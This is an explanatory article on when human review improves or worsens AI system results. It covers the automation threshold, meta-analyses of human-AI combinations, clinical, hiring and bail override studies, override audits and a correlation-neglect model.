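# When human involvement stops helping AI systems: human-in-the-loop and human-optional work

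## What separates a human-in-the-loop system from a human-optional one?

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system that waits for a person's input or approval before it acts or finishes its task. A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or replace its answer or action with their own (an override). A human-out-of-the-loop system acts with nobody approving or supervising it.

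All three arrangements are common in daily life. A navigation app that proposes a route and waits for the driver to accept it has a human in the loop. Adaptive cruise control has a human on the loop, because the car keeps its own distance from the traffic ahead while the driver watches the road and can brake at any moment. A mail server that rejects junk messages before they reach an inbox has a human out of the loop.

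People use the term "human-in-the-loop" loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to AI systems that include human feedback or intervention in their operation, which covers nearly every chatbot. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) observed that technology executives promise there will always be humans in the loop, but that it remains unclear who these people are and where they fit. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue that several systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, because the person is in control and the AI only supports them. Legal usage also differs, and the law-review article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) treats the usual definition as misleading.

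Even a strict definition of human-in-the-loop covers very different jobs. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) show this with a route planner in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. In what they call trivial monitoring, the planner presents one route and the driver can only accept or reject it, so the driver cannot fix a bad route, however well they know the roads. In endpoint action, the planner presents several routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver takes part throughout, from choosing where and when to travel to setting the number of stops. Menus also have a practical limit, because a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but a menu covering every combination of answers would need 2²⁰ options, more than a million. In military usage, the term depends on who authorizes force, and an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that a system may still be called human-in-the-loop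 after the number of targets exceeds what any operator can review.

"Human-optional" has no settled definition, and it is not among the five terms Chiodo and colleagues list for the ways people and automated systems share decisions. Here it means that a system meets the required standard without a person, even if a person could still improve the result. Applying the term requires a stated task and a stated standard, because it describes how good the output is, while "human-in-the-loop" and related terms describe who has to act. A system can therefore be both human-in-the-loop and human-optional. For example, a hospital may require a doctor to sign every reading from a system that would meet the standard without the doctor. A company's chatbot that answers customers unsupervised is not human-optional if it gets too many answers wrong.

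### Three results on the same task

Finding out whether the person helps requires measuring how the human alone, the AI alone, and the two combined perform on the same task. Studies often leave out the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments that report all three, points out this gap in research on generative AI.

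Augmentation means that the human and AI together do better than the human alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that they do better than either one alone. Harmful involvement means that they do worse than the AI alone on the chosen measure. Augmentation and harmful involvement occur together whenever the combined result is better than the human's but worse than the AI's. A hospital that compares assisted doctors only with unassisted ones would then see a gain, but it couldn't tell that the AI would have done better by itself.

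Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Combined | Combined vs human | Combined vs AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Naming birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

On the reviews, the AI helped the people and the people hurt the AI. On the birds, the combination was better than either.

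These figures come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The researchers recruited 225 workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had each label 30 items. Some separated genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from invented ones, some sorted bird photographs into ten species, and some classified satellite images. The "AI" was a mock-up with fixed answers, so every participant saw it get 22 out of 30 right, or 73%, although the researchers told participants that its accuracy was 90%. Because the AI was equally accurate in every task, the contrast between reviews and birds must come from the tasks and the people.

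Each task had two assisted groups. One saw only the AI's answers, and the other also saw warnings on ten items from categories where the AI did badly, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. On reviews and birds, only the warned group did significantly better than people working alone, by about 14 and 8 points respectively, so the combined figures of 69% and 90% appear to belong to that group. The complementarity on birds therefore applies to people who knew where the AI failed. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI. On the satellite images, where people alone reached about 90%, neither kind of help made a significant difference, so a human advantage did not guarantee a gain.

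The result also depends on how the person's and the AI's answers are combined. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements across ten datasets. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the second, a person and the AI answer independently, and another person settles any disagreement. When the AI was right, the second arrangement reached the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often, because people in the usual arrangement seldom changed their minds when given correct advice. The second arrangement did worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time. A poor combined result may therefore be due more to the arrangement than to the people in it.

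### Overtaking the person and overtaking the combination

The automation threshold is the level of capability above which an AI system working alone outperforms both a human working alone and the two working together. An AI that is more accurate than the human can still be below this threshold, because the human may be right on some of the items the AI gets wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a case between human-in-the-loop and human-optional. The researchers, working at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, while individual human raters averaged 75.1% and a majority vote of raters reached 80.6%. By the usual reasoning, the AI's higher accuracy would make the raters unnecessary.

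The AI also gave each sentence a confidence score. On the 280 sentences that scored 0.62 or lower, the AI was 60.5% accurate, while the raters' majority vote was 71.3% accurate. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. The researchers chose the cut-off from those that scored highest on the same sentences, which probably overstates the first gain a little, though a range of cut-offs beat the AI alone.

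Whether a system is human-optional depends on the standard the job requires. This fact-checker is human-optional if the job requires 85% accuracy, even though people still improve its work, but not if the job requires 90%.

Two theoretical papers help explain the gap between the two marks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information with an AI's recommendation. A person who weighed both perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, because they could adopt its answer whenever it was the better guide. In the model, the automation threshold, beyond which the AI alone beats the combination, arises because real people combine the two imperfectly. Its position therefore depends on how people use the AI as well as on how good the AI is, and an AI that improves while people's use of it does not will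 eventually cross it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) likewise derives one threshold for the combination to beat the human alone and another for the AI alone to beat the combination.

### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

A piece of bookkeeping shows when a person raises or lowers the accuracy of a given AI. Suppose the AI errs at rate *e*. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. Corrections add *e·c* to accuracy, and spoiled answers subtract (1 − *e*)·*f*, so

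change in accuracy = *e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

The identity holds for any task in which each final answer is simply right or wrong. It assumes nothing about psychology.

Suppose a fairly good reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 50%) and spoils one right answer in twenty (*f* = 5%). If the AI errs on 20% of cases, 10,000 cases contain 2,000 errors and 8,000 right answers. The reviewer corrects 1,000 and spoils 400, a net gain of 600 cases, or 6 percentage points. If the AI errs on only 5% of cases, the same reviewer corrects 250 of 500 errors and spoils 475 of 9,500 right answers, a net loss of 225 cases, or 2.25 percentage points. Gains and losses are equal when the AI's error rate is *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 9% for this reviewer. Below that rate, the review makes the results worse.

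The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its results. At a 5% error rate there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the share of errors the reviewer corrects has to be more than 19 times the share of right answers they spoil. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who spoils 5% of right answers (*f* = 5%) makes the results worse overall even if they correct every error.

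Clinical data show how much the two shares vary. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts give *e*, *c* and *f* directly. Four of the seven:

| Study | AI error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | Combined vs AI alone |
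|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal endoscopy | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | +7.3 points |
| Ulcerative colitis endoscopy | 20% | 63% | 10% | +4.3 points |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | −3.0 points |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | −3.6 points |

The colitis and knee studies are the most useful to compare because the AI's error rate was the same in both, and the clinicians caught about the same share of its errors. But the radiologists reading knees changed twice as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones, and that alone turned a gain into a loss. The ECG readers were 59% accurate alone and 66% accurate with the AI, but the AI was 70% accurate by itself, so human involvement can lower accuracy even when the AI is far from perfect. Only the colorectal study used a real AI tool. The other three used simulated ones, so these rows are better evidence of how clinicians handle advice than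 of how good medical AI is.

Campagner and colleagues also prove a version of the condition that is easier to check in practice. It applies when the AI is more accurate than the person and any answer they agree on is kept. The combination is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person's answer is chosen over the AI's.

A person's *c* and *f* can vary. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with committees of three human raters on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems. The AI scored 65.3% and the unassisted committees 62.5%. The committees were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. A method that always chose whichever of the two was right would have scored 78.0%, 12.7 points more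 than the AI alone.

The researchers then showed raters three candidate answers from the model. The committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions it had got right. Their overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison was observational, so seeing the candidate answers may not explain all of the change. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's accuracy measured with one system may not hold with a better one, or even with a different interface.

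### What counts as performance

The evidence so far concerns accuracy, and a different measure can reverse the conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a single accuracy figure doesn't account for time, money, or the fact that some mistakes are worse than others.

The first consideration is cost. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, handing 280 sentences to unassisted people produced about 30 more correct verdicts. At the study's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, that took roughly 60 hours of paid work, or two hours per additional correct verdict. Whether this counts as improving performance depends on what a correct verdict is worth. Speed alone can also rule out human review, because a reviewer who needs two minutes can't help a system that must block a fraudulent card payment while the customer is at the till.

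Rare but disastrous errors can justify keeping a reviewer who lowers accuracy. The reviewer who lowered the 5%-error system's accuracy by 2.25 points corrected 250 errors and spoiled 475 right answers. That reviewer still reduces total harm if an average corrected error would have done more than 1.9 times the harm of an average spoiled answer. If the corrected errors were missed tumours and the spoiled answers were unnecessary second scans, few hospitals would judge the reviewer by accuracy alone.

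## Does adding a person to an AI system improve results on average?

Across hundreds of experiments, people who work with an AI system usually do better than people who work alone. But on average they do worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

Much of this evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies. Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74. These described 106 experiments that measured all three results. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, because many tested several conditions or used several measures.

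The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary), with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, g = −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

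| Results pooled | Number | Combined vs human | Combined vs AI | Combined vs better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 (not significant) |

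The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each comparison, so figures that ought to match, such as −0.53 and −0.54, differ slightly.

The average effect of adding a person to an AI system, comparing the combined result with the AI alone, was +0.30. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to +0.62, so the true average could be zero. The +0.64 shows augmentation and the −0.23 shows no complementarity on average, but neither figure measures this effect.

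The +0.30 also combines two opposite results. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.53 where the AI was better alone, and raised it by 2.20 where the person was better alone. The second result is unsurprising, because those people could have beaten the AI by ignoring it. Their gain of 0.46 over working alone is more informative, because it means that skilled people got something useful even from a weaker AI. The hotel reviews are an example of the first case, and the bird photographs are an example of the second.

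In decision tasks, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't (p = 0.006).

Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no statistically significant difference to the results. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the loss from combining them was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. It was 0.12 with the AI's confidence displayed and 0.29 without. The loss was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

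### How much the average says about a new case

The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any single system. An estimated 97.7% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) was due to something other than sampling error. The estimated variance implies that true effects differ between settings with a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If those effects follow a bell curve, about two in five combinations beat whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. The raw counts are similar for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the combination beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 results and the AI alone in 165.

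The average also describes mainly one arrangement. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance:

- Physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI sorted images, kept those on which it expected to beat a person, and passed on the rest. The combination was 84% accurate, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
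- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.

The average for these experiments was +0.22, but they supplied only four results, too few to show that dividing the work helps.

The systems were also older and often simpler than those in use in 2026. Combinations of a person and a simple machine-learning model scored 0.59 lower than the better of the two working alone, while combinations that used deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, scored only 0.02 lower. Another 65 results came from mock-ups with no working AI.

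The losses also shrank over time, from 0.56 in 2020 and 0.47 in 2021 to about zero in 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing the combinations. Later experiments may also have tested AI systems that were weaker relative to their participants. That would explain why the combined result went from slightly below the AI alone to well above it, while the gain over the human alone stayed between 0.58 and 0.81.

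A referee of an earlier draft also objected that these averages reveal little about the rare but serious errors that organisations keep people involved to catch. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the objection in its *Peer Review Information*, and the final paper accepts it.

### Newer evidence on generative AI

In October 2026 the same team published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for experiments, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. They screened 15,495 records and included 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 results, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

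The combination again beat the human alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the human or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers still didn't test the AI alone. Its confidence interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that the losses have grown. Without the experiments the team flagged as outliers, the loss was 0.20 and still statistically significant.

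In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro suggested that generative AI, which people can use to draft and revise, suits collaboration better than earlier systems did. The newer average does not show a general advantage, although it combines creation tasks with decision tasks.

In the newer data, human-AI combinations did better relative to the human or AI alone, whichever performed better, when the two handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). This supports the hint from the three earlier experiments. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone (p = 0.002), which the 2024 analysis had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as leads for further experiments because they compared many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons.

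An automated review can also make mistakes. The researchers and a second AI from a different developer both checked 30 papers at each stage. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. These checks are small, and two AI models may make the same mistakes. Peer review takes time, so the experiments probably tested older models than the best available in late 2026.

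Individual experiments from 2026 had mixed results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the model without a person and people without the model. All three also used recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how new business ventures would perform. Combining the best expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not beat the model alone. However, the researchers combined the forecasts by calculation afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the expert and the model would have done working together.

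### Experts and formulas before modern AI

Comparisons of this kind are much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' judgement with simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would succeed in training. With at most one exception, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

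*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

These studies compared the expert with the formula, so they don't show whether an expert who saw the formula's answer could have improved on it. Meehl gave the best-known example of a case where an expert could. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. That person should overrule the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

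The broken-leg example works because the fact is certain, settles the question and is missing from the formula. Most reasons for overruling a system are weaker, such as a good impression in an interview. The value of human discretion therefore depends on how often people mistake a weak reason for a decisive one. Researchers can measure this in workplaces where staff can overrule a system.

### Overrides in hiring and bail

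*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The data covered 300,000 hires in jobs such as call-centre work, according to the news report *Who's better at making hiring decisions* (2015). The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. According to an early abstract of *Discretion in Hiring*, firms introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, which let the researchers compare hiring with and without it. Testing increased new workers' time in the job by about 15%.

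The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants to choose from were similar. If they had made those exceptions because they knew something useful, their workers should have been better. The researchers also found it unlikely that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. This is a tendency across managers, so some individual exceptions may still have been good.

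*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the share of judges whose overrides of an algorithm helped. It covers bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. The algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The judges often override it in both directions.

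A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if they judge risk well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its average level. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

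The successful judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

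Only a minority of judges in this city could tell when to override the algorithm. Following it in every case would have reduced misconduct on average. Letting only the best 10% of judges override it could have reduced misconduct further, if the court had known who they were. These figures come from one city and one algorithm, so the 10% can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

### How an organisation can test its own system

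The most reliable test is a trial that randomly assigns similar cases to people alone, the AI alone or the two together, and scores all the results against the same standard. Vaccaro recommends such tests in MIT Sloan's article because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also argue that anyone who advertises a human in the loop should have evidence that the person has an effect.

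We can't reliably predict how accurate a person will be with an AI by measuring each separately. *ChatBench* (2025) compared users alone, AI models alone and users with AI on the same questions. An AI's accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Predictions based on both the users' and the AI's separate accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63.

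A trial needs many cases to detect a small difference. To tell 88% accuracy from 90%, an organisation needs about 3,800 cases in each arm by the usual statistical standards. It needs fewer if it records the AI's own answer on every case in the combined arm, because it can then compare the two results case by case. It also needs enough reviewers that a single unusually good or bad one doesn't decide the outcome.

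A cheaper method is an override audit, which uses existing records. For each case, the organisation needs the AI's original answer, the final answer and the correct answer. It counts the AI errors that people corrected and the correct answers they changed to wrong ones. The audit can leave out cases in which the person accepted the AI's answer, because they don't affect the difference between the combination and the AI alone.

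Suppose reviewers override the AI in 500 of 10,000 cases. They turn 180 wrong answers into right ones and 240 right answers into wrong ones, and in the other 80 cases they replace one wrong answer with another. The overrides result in 60 fewer correct answers, which lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 180 to 240 less than once in a hundred times. In a smaller audit with the same proportions, a split of 18 to 24 could easily be due to chance.

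The bail study is a good reason to repeat the count for each reviewer, because a poor average can hide a few people whose overrides help. But most reviewers will have too few overrides for a firm conclusion, and in a large group some will look skilled by luck. A sensible check is whether the best reviewers in one period are also the best in the next.

An audit does not show how people would perform without the AI, because the AI's recommendations change their decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

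Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out further limits of judging a human-AI combination by its past accuracy. An overall gain can hide losses for particular groups of people, and the result may change when the AI is updated or its users learn.

### Why missing outcomes bias an audit

Auditing overrides requires knowing the correct answer, which an override sometimes makes impossible to learn. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, the court learns whether the defendant misbehaves, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and banks with loans they refuse.

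Suppose judges override the algorithm in 200 cases. They release 100 people it would have detained, and 25 of them later miss court or face a new arrest. They also detain 100 people it would have released. An audit that used only the known outcomes would count 75 good overrides and 25 bad ones, making the judges look far better than the algorithm.

That conclusion could reverse depending on how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, which the court's records can't show. If 35 would have misbehaved, the judges made 110 good overrides and 90 bad ones in total, and prevented 10 cases of misconduct on balance. If only 15 would have, the judges made 90 good overrides and 110 bad ones, and caused 10 extra cases.

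If judges have any useful information beyond the risk score, they tend to release the safer defendants at each score and detain the riskier ones. An audit that assumes detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score therefore underestimates the detained defendants' risk and is unfair to the judges.

Angelova and colleagues solved the problem by using the fact that defendants came before judges more or less at random, so that each judge saw a similar mix of people. The method has three steps:

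1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them and others release fewer. Follow the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges, and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This gives the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score.
2. Repeat the calculation for many different scores, so that there is a result for each share of defendants the algorithm might release.
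3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the share that the judge actually released.

The answer depends on extending the trend correctly. The researchers got similar results when they extended it in several ways, including one where they stopped at the most lenient real judge and calculated upper and lower limits for the rest.

An organisation with less data can sometimes collect the missing outcomes directly. Where mistakes are minor and reversible, it can let the AI's answer stand in a random sample of the cases that reviewers wanted to override, and record the outcomes. Where that would be unsafe or unfair, it can calculate the result under the best and worst plausible assumptions about the missing outcomes. If the reviewers help under one assumption and do harm under the other, the audit is inconclusive.

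## Why can a knowledgeable person make an accurate system worse?

A person who weighed an AI's answer perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. So when human involvement does harm, either the person misused the answer or the involvement caused a problem that accuracy doesn't measure, such as delay. People misuse an AI's answer by trusting it too much, trusting it too little, or mistaking it for independent confirmation of what they already know. Knowledgeable people are especially prone to the last mistake because they already know more of what the AI tells them.

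### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues show how valuable a second opinion can be, using the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor flags 70% of those who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't, and an AI has the same rates. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them and 9,990 healthy people, so someone she flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to hers, 490 ill people and about 100 healthy people get flagged by both, so someone with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above 50%, it takes both flags to justify it.

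Suppose instead that the doctor and the AI react to the same shadow on the X-ray, so they always flag the same people. The second flag then adds no information, and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%, and may start a harmful treatment that she would have withheld without the AI.

This mistake, treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people made it and a radiology experiment in which experts did too. Most real cases lie between the two versions of the example, because the person and the AI share only some of their evidence. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It is 0 if all of that information is new to the person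 and 1 if none of it is.

### The value of new information and the cost of misuse

In the model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as the price a house will fetch. There are many small clues to this number, and the person and the AI each average the clues they have. Capability means precision here, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors, so a source with twice the precision has half the average squared error. The person's precision is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and τ₀ is the precision of the starting guess that anyone could make, for example from average prices in the area.

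The loss is the average squared error of the final estimate. It is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. Amin and colleagues prove that

benefit of assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misuse

The benefit of assistance is how much the person's loss falls when they get the AI's answer. The value of the new information is how much the loss would fall if they weighed everything perfectly. This value is never negative. The penalty is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and the perfectly weighed one. Assistance hurts the person when the penalty is larger than the value of the new information.

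To calculate the penalty, the model needs a particular kind of misuse, and Amin and colleagues choose correlation neglect. Their person knows how precise each source is but treats the AI's answer as independent of their own evidence. The resulting loss is

combined loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss the person would have if the sources really were independent. The second term is the extra loss caused by overlap, and it is zero when there is no overlap. Overlap increases the loss because the AI provides less new information and because the person counts the shared clues twice.

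Double counting gives the person's own evidence too much weight, because the AI's answer already includes part of it. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1, τ_A = 1.3 and λ = 0.67, someone who weighed everything perfectly would put about 43% of the weight on the starting guess, 43% on their own evidence and 15% on what is new in the AI's answer. Someone who neglects the overlap puts 30%, 57% and 13% on them.

Two thresholds follow from comparing the losses. The AI improves on the person alone only if its precision is above the augmentation threshold:

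τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, this is negative, so even a weak AI helps. The AI alone beats the combination if its precision is above

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

The automation threshold is the higher of this value and τ_H, because the AI must also beat the person working alone.

### The same person at three levels of overlap

Amin and colleagues work through a case in which the starting guess and the person both have a precision of 1. The table applies their formulas to this case. Lower losses are better.

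| Overlap (λ) | AI precision | Human alone | AI alone | Combined | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | Combined |
| 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | AI alone |
| 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | Human alone |
| 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | Combined |
| 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | AI alone |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.525 | Human alone |
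| 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.517 | AI alone |

At an overlap of 0.45, the combination is best until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55, and after that the AI does better alone. At 0.67, assistance makes the person worse until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, and the combination is best only from there to about 1.10. In this example, complementarity becomes impossible once the overlap reaches 0.75, so at 0.85 the combination is never best, and the AI alone is best as soon as its precision passes the person's, which is 1.

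In the rows for an overlap of 0.67, the value of the AI's new information exceeds the penalty for misusing it only at higher precision. When the AI's precision is 0.3, the information adds 0.009 and misuse subtracts 0.020, so the person ends up worse off. At 0.9, the information adds 0.038 and misuse subtracts 0.026. The penalty grows because the person gives more weight to an answer they misread, but the value grows faster. At 1.3, the person still gains from the AI, but the AI would still do better without the person.

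In this example, assistance raises the person's own loss by at most about 2% when the overlap is 0.67, and by at most about 7% when it is 0.85. Correlation neglect alone is therefore unlikely to explain a very large drop in performance.

### Is automation inevitable?

The model's prediction that an improving AI will eventually do better alone, which Amin and colleagues call "inevitable" automation, depends on several assumptions.

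The most important condition is that there is some overlap. If there is none (λ = 0), the combined loss is 1/T, which is always lower than the AI's loss, so the person adds something however good the AI becomes. Even then, the person has to give the AI's evidence enough weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* presents a follow-up model for yes-or-no questions. In that model, a person with no overlap always adds something if they give the AI's evidence at least half the weight it deserves. If they give it only a quarter of the weight it deserves, the AI alone overtakes the combination once it is twice as capable as the person.

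The prediction also assumes that people keep making the same mistake. Better training would raise the threshold, and so would an interface that separated the AI's new evidence from what the person already knew. But even a person who weighs the evidence perfectly adds nothing if the AI eventually has every clue they have.

An AI also can't keep improving forever on limited information. A diagnostic system may have access to a patient's scans and records but not to how the patient walks into the room. Suppose the overlap is 0.45 and the system's precision stops rising at 1.2 because it has used everything in its records. It never reaches 1.55, so the combination of human and system stays best until someone gives the system a new source of information.

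Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves. If a doctor knows 45% of what is in a set of records, and an AI picks up clues from those records at random, she will know about 45% of the clues the AI has used, however many that is. But real systems don't learn at random, and the follow-up study measured different overlaps for two AI models on the same kinds of question. People can also change the overlap. A doctor who examines the patient instead of rereading a scan the AI has already read contributes more new information.

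The time and money that human involvement takes could make a system human-optional much sooner than the model predicts. At an overlap of 0.45 and an AI precision of 2, even a perfect weigher would lower the AI's loss only from 0.333 to 0.331. Few organisations would pay someone for so small a gain, and the delay could outweigh it. Ferrario and colleagues list burdens that accuracy comparisons leave out, including longer decisions, mental effort, training and monitoring. They propose that researchers look for efficient complementarity, in which the gain justifies the resources the collaboration uses.

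### Too little trust

The follow-up study tested its model on data from the ChatBench experiment. The sample contained 2,199 answers from 315 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from one of two AI models and gave a final answer.

The AI raised their accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, the stronger model, they reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

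People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which was a larger mistake than double counting. The estimated overlap was only about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in maths, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much of the overlap people noticed.

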